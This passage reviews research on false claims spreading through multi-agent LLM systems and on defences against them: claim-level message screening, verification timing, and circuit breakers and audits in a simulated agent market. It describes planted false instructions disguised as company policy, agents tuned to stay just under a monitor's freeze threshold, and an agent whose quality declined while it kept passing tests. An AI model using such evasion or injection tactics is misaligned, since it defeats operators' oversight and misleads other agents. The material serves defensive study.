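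The calculations also show that cutting links can make agents less accurate. If each agent alone is right 65% of the time and the team takes majority votes, an agent needs the opinions of at least 16 others to be right 90% of the time. If agents are gullible enough, a network with that many links is already above the threshold, so no arrangement of the 32 agents can both reach 90% accuracy and stay below it. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when they share a model.

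Niu and colleagues then tested six copies of a live model, grok-4.3. As the number of links per agent rose from two to four to five, the average number of neighbours that adopted the seeded claim rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. But the researchers stated in each prompt how reliable every source was, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had a private source less reliable than the false report, so the researchers had in effect fixed the adoption rate at one third. The test shows that more links expose more agents to the claim, but it doesn't measure how readily the model would adopt a false claim without reliability figures.

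*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the threshold number as something to estimate for each deployment, because shared causes of failure and repeated contacts can change it.

### Six frameworks with a planted claim

In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used a plausible false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's system-level instructions, which a model receives before any task, and ran teams in six frameworks.

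| Framework | How information flows | Agents | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | One-way chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain in which later agents read all earlier documents | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star around a manager | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star around a supervisor | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Shared conversation | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Shared conversation | 3 | 100% |

In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up infected in every run. The teams included reviewers or quality-assurance agents, but these did not reliably stop the claim. The team's structure mainly affected how fast the claim spread. In a chain it advanced one agent at a time, in LangGraph it had reached most of the team by the second step, and in the shared conversations it reached everyone within about three steps. The teams were very small, though, and AutoGen's had only three agents.

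The first agent also had little reason to question the notice, because it appeared in the agent's system-level instructions, which models usually treat as authoritative. In separate experiments, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims through ordinary messages and checked whether the claims ended up in the final product. Plainly worded claims did so in at most about 12% of runs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the rate was 47%.

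The false claim spread much more often when the message presented it as a cooperative instruction, with phrases such as "per company policy". It then reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star shape as CrewAI but failed in every run, so the spread depends on how a framework passes instructions and results around, as well as on its graph.

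Other experiments produced much smaller effects from a single bad input. Yu and colleagues gave their Qwen teams multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. Errors in one agent's input lowered the share of correct answers by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while errors in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Accuracy is a different measure from adoption of a false claim, because an agent can adopt a false claim that doesn't change the answer. Many answers were also wrong without these errors. In one fully connected team, errors in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

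### Errors that nobody planted

Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the main tests they planted no errors, and each agent revised the earlier agents' answers. Across the three-agent chains, a score for false or unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last.

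This may have more to do with the models than with the chain. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, the scores for LLaMA and for the third position are identical to six decimal places. LLaMA might have scored 0.27 on its own. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next and found that 55% were corrected or weakened, 7% became worse, and 15% were deleted or wrongly "corrected".

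### Hub and leaf

Xie and colleagues planted a false claim either at the hub of a star network or at a leaf, one of the workers. The claim infected 100% of agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI when it started at the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at a leaf.

In the mathematical model, a false claim that starts at the hub also has the most early growth, but the difference is much smaller. In a star of four agents, early growth is √3 (about 1.7) times as large when the claim starts at the hub as when it starts at a leaf.

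If these teams had four agents, as in the main experiment, one infected agent would put a run at 25%. LangGraph's leaf average of 9.7% would then mean that at least 61% of its runs ended with no infected agent, not even the worker with the planted claim. For CrewAI, the figure would be at least 36%. So containment by the hub can't fully explain the low leaf figures. One possible reason so many LangGraph runs ended without an infected agent is that a LangGraph worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it.

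The comparison is still a reason for operators to check hubs first. But leaves aren't necessarily safe, because a false claim from a leaf reaches every agent if the hub accepts it.

### What a late correction leaves behind

Xie and colleagues also sent corrections at different steps and counted the rounds of polluted output before each one. The average was 1.0 rounds for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They call this consensus inertia and argue that later corrections must overcome a longer chain of work built on the error.

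The figures support only part of that argument. The count stops when the correction arrives, so it rises almost automatically with each step of delay. It measures how much work may need redoing, but not whether the agents accept the correction or how long they take to recover. The recipient also changed, from the architect at step 2 to the quality-assurance engineer at step 4 and back to the architect at step 6.

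### Several failures in a control network

Engineers study related questions in networks of robots and other machines. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a team that has to agree on a meeting time. The agents are not language models. Each agent keeps moving its estimate towards those of its neighbours, which arrive after a delay, while random noise disturbs it. An agent fails if its estimate differs from the team average by more than a set tolerance. Liu and colleagues calculate how far each of the other agents is likely to stray from that average in its worst 10% of cases, given that certain agents have failed.

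The number of failures matters most when every agent is linked to every other. With 20 agents and a tolerance of 4, suppose each failed agent is 4 units from the average. One failure gives each remaining agent an expected deviation of 4/19, or 0.2 units, in the opposite direction. Seven failures give 28/13, or 2.2 units, more than half the tolerance. It makes no difference which agents fail. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since deviations from an average must add up to zero. That part is not contamination, because the other agents don't adopt the failed agents' estimate.

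A failed agent's position matters more when there are few links between agents. If the agents form a line, risk falls with distance from the failed agent. Several failures close together create one wide zone of high risk, while scattered failures create separate smaller zones.

In a star network of 20 agents, by contrast, it hardly matters which agent fails. The formulas give the remaining workers an expected deviation of 0.21 units if the hub fails and 0.22 if a worker does, a far smaller difference than the tenfold gap in LangGraph. The hub in this network only averages numbers, whereas LangGraph's supervisor decides what the workers do next. Liu and colleagues write that the hub is the agent most at risk from failures elsewhere, but their own formulas give it an expected deviation of 0.03 units after one worker fails, compared with 0.22 for the other workers.

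Extra links in these networks can raise the risk near a failure, because messages arrive late and tightly linked agents react strongly to old information. With the delay used in the study, a fully linked team can settle on a time with up to 31 agents but never with 32, even without noise. With the same delay, a line of agents can settle at any length.

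## Screening messages at three levels of strictness

Cutting links between agents can slow the spread of a false claim, but it also deprives the agents of information they may need. Xie and colleagues instead keep every link and screen the messages sent over it. They argue that a company's communication graph usually comes with the framework the company uses, that an add-on can rarely change the graph, and that changing it would alter the agents' roles. Their screening layer works only on messages and doesn't require retraining any models.

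### One message through the layer

Suppose the forecasting agent from the factory example sends a message with three claims. The sales report covers January to March, the company sold 105,000 units in that period, and a competitor is about to close. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into these claims. A much smaller model then compares each one with a record of confirmed claims and gives it a colour:

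- Green means that the claim follows from the record. The layer confirms it and lets it through.
- Red means that the claim contradicts the record.
- Yellow means that the record neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

If the record contains the reporting period and the true sales figure of 10,500, the first claim is green, the second is red and the third is yellow.

The layer can then verify yellow claims by searching for evidence, which in these tests came from a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built. GPT-4o-mini judges each claim against that evidence. Claims it finds true turn green, and those it finds false turn red. If the evidence is inconclusive, the claim stays yellow and the layer passes it on with a tag marking it as uncertain.

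A single red claim holds up the whole message until the forecaster rewrites it, and the new version goes through the same steps. When the retries run out, the layer drops any claim that is still red and tags any that is still yellow as high-risk before forwarding it. Without a limit on retries, a forecaster that kept repeating its error could leave the buyer and the planner waiting forever.

The worst mistake in the first comparison is a false green, because the layer then treats an unsupported claim as confirmed. Xie and colleagues tested several models on human-labelled claims. The percentages they report fit a set of 52 claims, of which the evidence supported eight. The small model they chose gave a false green to one of the other 44 claims, while GPT-4o-mini did so for nine. But the small model recognised only four of the eight supported claims, so many true claims would need further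 checks or a rewrite. A larger version of the same model gave no false greens and was more accurate overall, but they used the small one because they had limited computing power.

### Three ways to treat an uncertain claim

The three settings differ only in what happens to yellow claims. Speed, the lightest, tags them and forwards them without verification. Balanced verifies them only when they come from a hub, such as an agent that combines results or makes decisions. Strict verifies them all. In the factory, Speed would tag the rumour about the competitor and forward it to the buyer, while Strict would look for evidence first.

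Speed depends heavily on what the record contains at the start. As Xie and colleagues describe it, only claims that follow from the record can be added, so Speed can block a false claim only if the record already contradicts it. Their tasks probably suited this approach because they required agents to load a particular data file, check calculations with a particular tool or look up a particular fact, which gave the layer something definite to compare claims with.

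### What each setting achieved

Xie and colleagues tested the layer with live models in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, which represent a chain, a shared conversation and a star respectively. They used 20 tasks each from data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, and planted one false claim in each run. The claim was stated plainly in a third of the runs and disguised as a cooperative instruction or a security warning in the rest. They ran every combination of framework, task and form of the claim twice, for a total of 1,080 runs for each defence.

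The layer was compared with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own output before sending it. AGrail replaces any message it judges unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard works out which agents each agent may hand work to, rejects other handoffs and looks for an allowed route.

In the table, a run avoids infection if the false claim stays out of the final product. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures.

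| Defence | Infection avoided | Safe completion | Tokens per safe completion | Tokens per usable result, counting failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | about 40,000 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | about 24,000 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | about 34,000 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | about 62,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | about 180,000 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | about 80,000 |

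The cost of running a model depends largely on how many tokens, or pieces of text, it reads and writes. Xie and colleagues count tokens only for runs that ended safely, which makes a defence that usually fails look cheaper than it is. The last column also counts failed runs, on the assumption that they use as many tokens as safe ones. Speed is then the cheapest defence per safe run, because two thirds of the runs with self-reflection fail.

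Strict uses 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed and raises safe completion by five percentage points. It takes 218 seconds per safe completion, compared with 150 for Speed. The improvement in the rate of infection avoided comes almost entirely from the data analysis tasks, where it rose from 83% under Speed to 99% under Strict. In mathematics the rate rose only from 93% to 94%, and on general knowledge it fell from 93% to 89%. An operator should therefore compare the settings on its own tasks before choosing Strict.

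The layer performed worst on LangGraph. When the false claim looked like a cooperative instruction, the Speed setting avoided infection in only 58.3% of runs, compared with about 85% for the other two settings. When the claim looked like a security warning, all three settings avoided infection in 76.7% of runs. Verifying more claims made no difference there, so the remaining errors must have come from claims that the layer wrongly marked green, or that the verifier accepted or could not resolve.

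The layer also reduced the spread of the false claim inside the teams. In LangGraph, the share of agents holding it at the end fell from 80% with no defence to 18% under Speed and 4% under Strict. In AutoGen, it fell from 76% to 17% and 8%. When Xie and colleagues fitted their spread model to these runs, the transmission rate was much lower with the layer but the recovery rate was no higher, which suggests that the layer mainly prevents agents from adopting the claim rather than helping them drop it later.

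### Keeping the error out by stopping the work

AGrail and the control-flow guard avoided infection in more than three quarters of runs, but few of those runs produced anything usable. The averages understate this problem because they combine plain and disguised claims. The next table shows each framework's average results for plain and disguised claims separately.

| Defence | Plain claim: infection avoided | Plain claim: safe completion | Disguised claim: infection avoided | Disguised claim: safe completion |
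|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 85% | 83% | 6% | 6% |
| Speed | 97% | 95% | 86% | 84% |
| Balanced | 98% | 96% | 90% | 89% |
| Strict | 97% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| AGrail | 98% | 31% | 69% | 1% |
| Control-flow guard | 93% | 46% | 68% | 2% |

When claims were disguised, runs with AGrail or the control-flow guard almost never produced a usable result free of the error. Both guards contained the error largely by stopping the work. This is clearest in AutoGen's runs with plain claims, where AGrail and self-reflection both kept the claim out of every final product, but 97% of runs with self-reflection reached safe completion, compared with only 8% with AGrail. The tasks were clearly feasible, but AGrail prevented most of them from being finished.

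One likely reason is that AGrail discards a whole message over one bad claim and passes the next agent a placeholder, whereas the screening layer returns the bad claim for correction. The comparison doesn't test these two differences separately, so it doesn't show whether AGrail would do as well if it worked on single claims or let the sender try again. Xie and colleagues also adapted both rival defences to a task neither was designed for.

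Self-reflection has the opposite problem. It rarely interrupts the work, but it is almost useless against disguised claims. Xie and colleagues' headline result is an improvement from self-reflection's 32% to 89%, but the 32% is an average of 85% on plain claims and 6% on disguised ones.

### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also removed one part of the Strict setting at a time, a test known as an ablation.

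| Version | Infection avoided | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| No comparison or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| No blocking or return of claims | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Detecting suspicious claims without blocking them was barely better than no defence, because agents could still use the claims, and it used almost five times as many tokens. Splitting messages also matters, since a layer that judged whole messages avoided infection in only 40% of runs. That result had a standard deviation of 49 points, which Xie and colleagues treat as a reason for caution. But any yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate has that standard deviation, so it doesn't show whether this version is unstable.

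The 2.2% also implies that these runs used mostly disguised claims, because undefended teams usually resist plain ones. The fairest comparison is therefore with the complete Strict setting's 93% on disguised claims.

These results raise a doubt about Speed, which relies on tags for everything it can't check. Agents do pass such tags on reliably. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims with no clear evidence for or against them through chains of five agents. In some chains, each claim carried a record of its source, evidence and whether that evidence supported it. When all five agents used the same model, they reproduced this record in full in 84% to 94% of outputs, depending on the stage. At the end of the chain, 97% of claims still had their original meaning, compared with 63% without the record.

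The chains with records also used a fixed format with a separate field for the claim, which may explain part of the improvement. More importantly, Cao and Dou did not test whether agents rely less on a claim that carries a warning. If they don't, a tag that preserves the claim's wording could help a false claim reach later agents unchanged.

### False alarms

Every run in the main comparison by Xie and colleagues contained a planted false claim. The results therefore don't show how often the layer would delay a team that had made no mistake, which is the normal situation in most workplaces.

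False alarms can cancel out the benefits of screening. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested her company's tool, which checks handoffs between agents against fixed rules, such as a maximum discount, without using a language model. The 522 trials covered six simulated workflows, including invoicing and hospital triage. In the first version of the paper, she reported that halting on a violation improved results in all six.

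An audit then showed that the scoring for three workflows had counted any early halt as a prevented error. Elina read the records of all 94 halts and found that 58 had stopped a real defect, 35 were false alarms on correct work and one was a justified request for help. When she scored every halt without a verified defect as failed work, the tool worsened results in four of the six workflows. The hospital triage score fell by 61%.

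The strictest level of checking caused 22 of the 35 false alarms. In these cases, the tool had carried over failures from earlier trials and raised its checks to that level. It then required a source for every item but didn't recognise the format the agents had used. Another eight came from legitimately empty answers, such as a blank allergy list for a patient who has none. Elina has since corrected these faults, but has tested the corrections only on saved outputs.

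### When to check

An error is easier to catch before other agents use it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in reports on company finances. A researcher agent extracted the figures, an analyst calculated with them, a writer turned the results into prose and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Once a wrong cost figure has become "costs rose by 8.3%", a checker has to reverse the calculation to find the error.

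The experiment compared three arrangements, using a program that checks numbers against reference values. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived in the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. When every handoff was checked, the first check caught 75% of the errors and all three together caught 77%, so a team that can run only one check should put it right after the first agent.

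The comparison is unfair to late checks because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have lowered the survival rate. In a separate test, a similar program found 92% of the errors in the researcher's output and 67% of those in the reviewer's, so a late check that could send the report back might have prevented many errors. All the checks also had the right answers to compare with, which few real systems have.

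Correcting errors early left gaps in the work, too. In about a third of the cases the program caught, it removed the wrong figure but the next agent failed to insert the right one. A score for the reports' internal consistency fell from 4.44 out of 5 with the check at the end to 3.93 with checks at every handoff. Singh and Pawar point out that this score doesn't measure accuracy, so a fluent report built on a false figure can score higher than a correct one with a number missing.

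### Corrections that arrive late

A late correction can also do harm if the agents have already moved on. Itkin (2026) studies this with a mathematical model in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, and Itkin retitled it and narrowed its claims in September.

Each agent in the model holds a numerical estimate, which moves towards its neighbours' estimates and also receives a correction towards the truth. The correction is based on the agent's error some rounds earlier. If the neighbours have no effect, the rule is

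next error = current error − *k* × (error *d* rounds ago)

where *k* is the strength of the correction and *d* is its delay. Suppose an estimate is 10 units too high and *k* is 0.5. With no delay, the error shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With a delay of five rounds, it falls to 5 and then to 0, but the corrections still respond to the old error of 10. They push the estimate past the truth, and after six rounds it is 20 units too low. The swings then keep growing.

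The error dies out only if the strength of the correction, *k*, is above zero and below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), where *d* is the delay in rounds. This upper limit falls as the delay grows, from 2 with no delay to 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five.

Itkin found the same pattern in live models, but the test conditions made it likely. The test used eight numerical questions. A program calculated the delayed correction, and the agents had instructions to follow it. With *k* at 0.5, five of the six models showed clearly larger swings with a five-round delay than with no delay. This shows that agents can carry out the rule when told to, but not that ordinary fact-checking works this way.

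A more realistic test was inconclusive. Three agents answered 400 factual questions while four others kept giving wrong answers, and a verifier responded either immediately or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made their errors fluctuate more or less. On both sets of questions, the share of correct answers was about one percentage point higher with the delay, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

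The screening layer largely avoids this kind of delay because it holds each message until the checks are complete. The agents have to wait for those checks, which is partly why a safe run takes 150 to 218 seconds. Xie and colleagues suggest moving some checks out of the main workflow to save time, but other agents could then act on a claim before its correction arrived.

Itkin also uses the model to choose where to place a limited number of correctors. The method adds them one at a time, always choosing the agent where another corrector most reduces a measure of the network's sensitivity to disturbances. It achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In an example with three tightly linked groups of five agents, eight correctors cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most links cut it to 2.9.

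That result is a slight reason to doubt the Balanced setting, which uses its verification budget on hubs. But at most four of the 15 agents in the example had more links than the others, so at least half of the choices were between agents with the same number of links. Itkin has not tested the placement method with language models, and the guarantee does not cover the agents' average squared error. In the live tests by Xie and colleagues, checking only the hubs came within two percentage points of Strict's safe completion rate and used about half as many tokens.

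## Freezing, taxing and auditing agents in a simulated market

Message screening depends on a record of confirmed facts, which may not exist when agents with different owners trade with each other. The market's operator can still watch how the agents behave, and can then freeze an agent, tax its trades or inspect some of them at random.

### Circuit breakers in tiers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of AI agents, an idea taken from financial markets. Software would monitor for danger signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

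The response would depend on how serious the problem is. The mildest measures raise transaction costs for particular fast-moving agents or limit how often they can send requests. The most severe measure pauses all non-essential activity in the market. A halt automatically triggers an analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues also want a procedure for restarting safely when a halt was unwarranted.

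An exemption for essential agents could have helped the simulated bank, where the trading agent's failure also switched off the alerts about breached trading limits. But somebody has to decide in advance which agents are essential.

The same proposal includes taxes on agents that impose costs on others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee than an agent that adds something new. A tiny tax on every interaction could also discourage spam, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that it has downsides. Experiments could test how high to set such taxes and thresholds.

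### How SWARM scores an interaction

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested simpler versions of these rules in a simulation called SWARM. Each scenario has five to ten scripted agents and lasts 20 rounds. Honest agents do their tasks well, while opportunists seek immediate gain and produce work of uneven quality. Deceptive agents look productive without creating anything of value, and adversaries try to do as much harm as possible.

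SWARM gives each interaction a probability of being beneficial instead of calling it good or bad. It first combines four signals into a score *v* between −1 and 1. Progress on the task counts for 40%, and the other three signals count for 20% each: the amount of rework, rejections by a checker, and engagement. A formula then turns the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.42 gives about 0.70, and a perfect score of 1 gives only 0.88.

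Toxicity is the average of 1 − *p* over the interactions that agents accept, so with this formula it cannot fall below 0.12. In a test of the weights, honest agents averaged a *p* of 0.742, which corresponds to a toxicity of 0.258. (Adversaries in the same test averaged a *p* of 0.098, below the formula's minimum *p* of 0.12, so these averages may come from slightly different settings.) A summary page for *SWARM* describes toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems, so toxicity in a healthy market and a bad one can differ by a few hundredths.

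Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge they have not calibrated the formula against human judgments. If the formula is right, a toxicity of 0.30 means the signals look as they would if 30% of accepted interactions were harmful.

### What one interaction pays

Suppose two agents complete an interaction with a *p* of 0.7. In the baseline scenario, a beneficial interaction creates a surplus of 2 and a harmful one causes a loss of 1, so the expected surplus is

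0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1

The agents split this equally, so each gets 0.55, not counting payments between them and a bonus for reputation. A 10% tax on payoffs would leave each agent with about 0.50.

A harmful interaction also does 2 units of harm to the rest of the system, so the expected harm to others is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. Normally the two agents don't pay for this, but SWARM has a liability setting that can charge each of them from zero to 100% of that 0.6. At 100%, each agent earns 0.55 and pays 0.6, so each loses 0.05.

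Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, so it includes harm to others only to the extent that agents pay for it, and it doesn't count tax revenue as a benefit.

### Where to set the freeze threshold

SWARM's circuit breaker freezes an agent when its toxicity over a sliding window exceeds a threshold. Aiersilan and Savitt varied the threshold while keeping the other rules fixed, and ran each setting with five random seeds.

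| Freeze threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting gave the worst result on both measures. A likely reason is that its threshold of 0.20 is below the average toxicity of honest agents, about 0.26, so the breaker would freeze most honest agents as well. If some of the worse agents kept trading, average toxicity could rise even as activity collapsed.

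A threshold of 0.35, just above the honest average, produced the lowest toxicity. Toxicity was 0.027 (8%) lower than at the loosest setting, and welfare was 26% lower. The drop in toxicity is well outside the variation between the five runs (standard deviation about 0.01).

The results at 0.65 and 0.80 are identical, including the standard deviations. Either the breaker never fired at these settings, or it froze the same agents at the same moments.

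The best threshold therefore depends on how honest agents score, and an operator would have to measure that before switching the breaker on. The operator would have to measure it again when the tasks change, because harder tasks may bring more rework and raise honest agents' toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt tested no thresholds between 0.20 and 0.35 or between 0.35 and 0.50, so the best threshold could be some way from 0.35.

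### Taxes, audits and fading reputations

The transaction tax lowered welfare without making the market any safer.

| Tax | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| 5% | 0.297 | 121 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 109 |
| 15% | 0.304 | 99 |
| 20% | 0.307 | 91 |
| 30% | 0.313 | 72 |

Toxicity rose slightly with the tax. The tax rate is the same for honest and harmful trades, so it gives agents no reason to prefer honest ones, and scripted agents couldn't act on such a reason anyway. Part of the fall in welfare occurs only because the measure leaves out the tax revenue, which a real operator could spend on, for example, compensating victims or better monitoring.

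Random audits had almost no effect. As the chance of an audit rose from zero to 50%, toxicity stayed at about 0.30 and welfare fell from 112 to 107. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties are too weak. The first explanation doesn't fit their data, since toxicity was the same with no audits as with a 5% chance of one. A simpler explanation is that audits work mainly by deterring bad behaviour, and these agents can't change their behaviour in response to the risk of being caught.

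They also tested a rule that makes reputations fade, so that agents have to keep earning them. The market did best without it. Toxicity was 0.292 and welfare 118 when reputations never faded, compared with 0.303 and 108 when agents lost 30% of their reputation each round. Part of the welfare loss follows directly from the rule, because an agent's payoff includes its reputation.

### Charging agents for the harm they cause

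Aiersilan and Savitt tested making agents pay for the damage they do, as economists often recommend for polluters. When they raised each agent's liability from zero to 100%, toxicity stayed at 0.315 while welfare fell linearly from +262 to −67. They conclude that full liability makes the market unsustainable at this level of harm.

But at 100%, the payoff formula charges each agent for the full harm, so the harm is counted twice. With a toxicity of 0.315 and the baseline payoffs, an average interaction creates a surplus of 1.06 and does 0.63 of harm to others, so it is still a net benefit. Charging both agents in full takes 1.26, which is more than the surplus, so welfare turns negative.

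When each agent bore half of the harm, so that all of it was counted exactly once, welfare was still +97. With no liability, welfare was 262 because outsiders bore the harm and the figure left it out. The same interactions took place and did the same harm in both cases, so the fall from 262 to 97 isn't a new loss.

This gap in the welfare measure can make a bad market look better than a good one. The *SWARM* summary page reports that populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. It describes this as a measurement artifact that disappears once each agent bears at least half of the harm.

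### A market that stops and stays stopped

In the adversarial scenario, four honest agents share a market with two ordinary adversaries and two adaptive ones. After a freeze, an adaptive adversary behaves well for a short time until its score recovers, then exploits others again. The market has a freeze threshold of 0.60, a 5% tax and a 15% chance of audit.

The adversaries exploit the other agents for several rounds. Then activity falls to zero and stays there for the rest of the run. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the shutdown to the safety mechanisms themselves. On Savitt's (2026) page for the *SWARM* software, a demonstration shows an adversarial market collapsing around round 12.

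The attacks are the seed failure in a cascade of stoppages that leaves all eight agents idle, including the four honest ones. SWARM scores interactions, so an honest agent that keeps dealing with adversaries may build up a bad record and trip the breaker too. In the bank, by contrast, a diagram determines in advance which agents will stop.

Despite the collapse, average toxicity was only slightly higher in this scenario than in the baseline (0.308 compared with 0.300), because rounds without interactions add nothing to the average. Welfare is a better indicator, at 110 compared with 181, but it doesn't show whether the market has shut down or is running slowly, so an operator would also need to count the idle agents.

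None of SWARM's six main rules restarts a market that has stopped. Tomašev and colleagues do propose restarting a stopped market, after someone has analysed why it stopped. In the adversarial scenario, a reviewer who could tell the honest agents from the adversaries could release only the honest ones.

Adjusting the rules may not be enough when there are too many adversaries. Savitt reports that, across 11 scenarios, markets began to collapse when adversaries made up somewhere between 37.5% and 50% of the agents, and that tuning the rules only delayed the collapse. Savitt considers collusion detection the critical rule. A scenario with collusion detection and three adversaries among eight agents ran for all 20 rounds, but it also had one fewer adversary, no adaptive adversaries and different payoffs, so it's unclear whether detection prevented a collapse.

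### Staying just under the threshold

If the threshold is fixed, an agent can work out how much harm it can do without consequences. Suppose the breaker freezes agents whose average toxicity is above 0.35. An agent's normal interactions have a toxicity of 0.26, like those of an honest agent, and its worst possible interaction has a toxicity of 0.88. If 13% of its interactions are the worst possible and the rest are normal, its average is about 0.34. The agent can therefore make roughly one interaction in eight as harmful as possible without ever triggering the breaker, if it spreads the bad interactions out evenly.

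Aiersilan and Savitt scripted agents that do something like this, which they call threshold dancers. They put three dancers in a market with two honest agents and three cautious ones that copy their partners' behaviour. The market had the highest welfare of the seven main scenarios, at 355, but its toxicity of 0.353 was well above the baseline's 0.300, and no run met the researchers' success criteria. Some of the extra welfare comes from having eight agents instead of the baseline's five.

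The experiment is weak evidence of evasion because its freeze threshold of 0.80 was far above the market's average toxicity, so agents needed little skill to stay below it. In the threshold experiments, a breaker set at 0.80 had no more effect than one set at 0.65. A better test would put the same agents in a market with a threshold of 0.35 and compare it with a market that has no breaker.

A second experiment shows the weakness of pass-or-fail tests more clearly. A simulated agent gradually lowered the quality of its work over 579 interactions and cut its costs by 98%. It kept passing tests based on its acceptance rate and benchmark results, but the measures that track gradual change, including the trend in toxicity, all detected the decline.

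One remedy is to grade the response, so that an agent at 0.34 already faces higher costs or closer checks than one at 0.26. Tomašev and colleagues suggest another, hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but an agent that can see when others are frozen may still work out roughly where the limit is. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest agent to learn what it did wrong.

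### The 40% figure

The main claim about SWARM is that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40% without improving safety. The claim is based on comparing a baseline with no tax, circuit breaker or audits to a strict scenario with a 10% tax, a freeze threshold of 0.35 and a 25% chance of audit. Welfare was 181 in the baseline and 109 in the strict scenario, while toxicity was 0.300 in both.

These markets differ in more than their rules:

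| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunists | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversaries | 0 | 1 |
| Surplus from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others from a harmful interaction | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The strict market has an adversary and an extra opportunist, yet its toxicity is no higher than the baseline's. The rules may have improved safety by cancelling out the effect of the worse agents. The comparison could also understate how much the rules reduce welfare. The strict market has more agents and a larger surplus per interaction at the same toxicity, so without rules it might have produced more welfare than the baseline.

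The experiments that vary one rule at a time avoid this problem. The breaker, tax and audit experiments appear to start from the strict scenario, since all three have its welfare of 108.5 at the strict setting. Loosening only the breaker, from 0.35 to 0.80, raises welfare to 147 but also raises toxicity to 0.327. Removing only the tax raises welfare to 136 and slightly lowers toxicity. Removing only the audits changes little.

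The breaker made the market somewhat safer but had a considerable downside, and the tax did not make it safer. An operator of this market could drop the tax, keep the breaker and do better on both measures. Measuring the full downside of strict governance would require removing all the rules at once while keeping the same agents and payoffs, and no experiment does this.

Toxicity is an average per accepted interaction, so rules can reduce total harm even if toxicity stays the same. For example, a rule that stopped half of all trades at random would halve total harm but leave toxicity unchanged. Agents interacted considerably less under strict governance than in the baseline. This is an improvement only if the lost trades would have done more harm than they were worth.

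### Agents that can respond

With scripted agents, the main experiments only show what taxes, audits and liability cost when nobody changes their behaviour.

Aiersilan and Savitt ran a companion simulation in which the standard for accepting an interaction adapts over time. At full liability, the adaptive standard lowered toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed one. A charge for harm can therefore work when something in the market reacts to it. They also report that welfare recovers substantially when agents can learn to improve their work after a rejection. The 34% and 137% figures are hard to compare with the main results, where welfare at full liability was negative.

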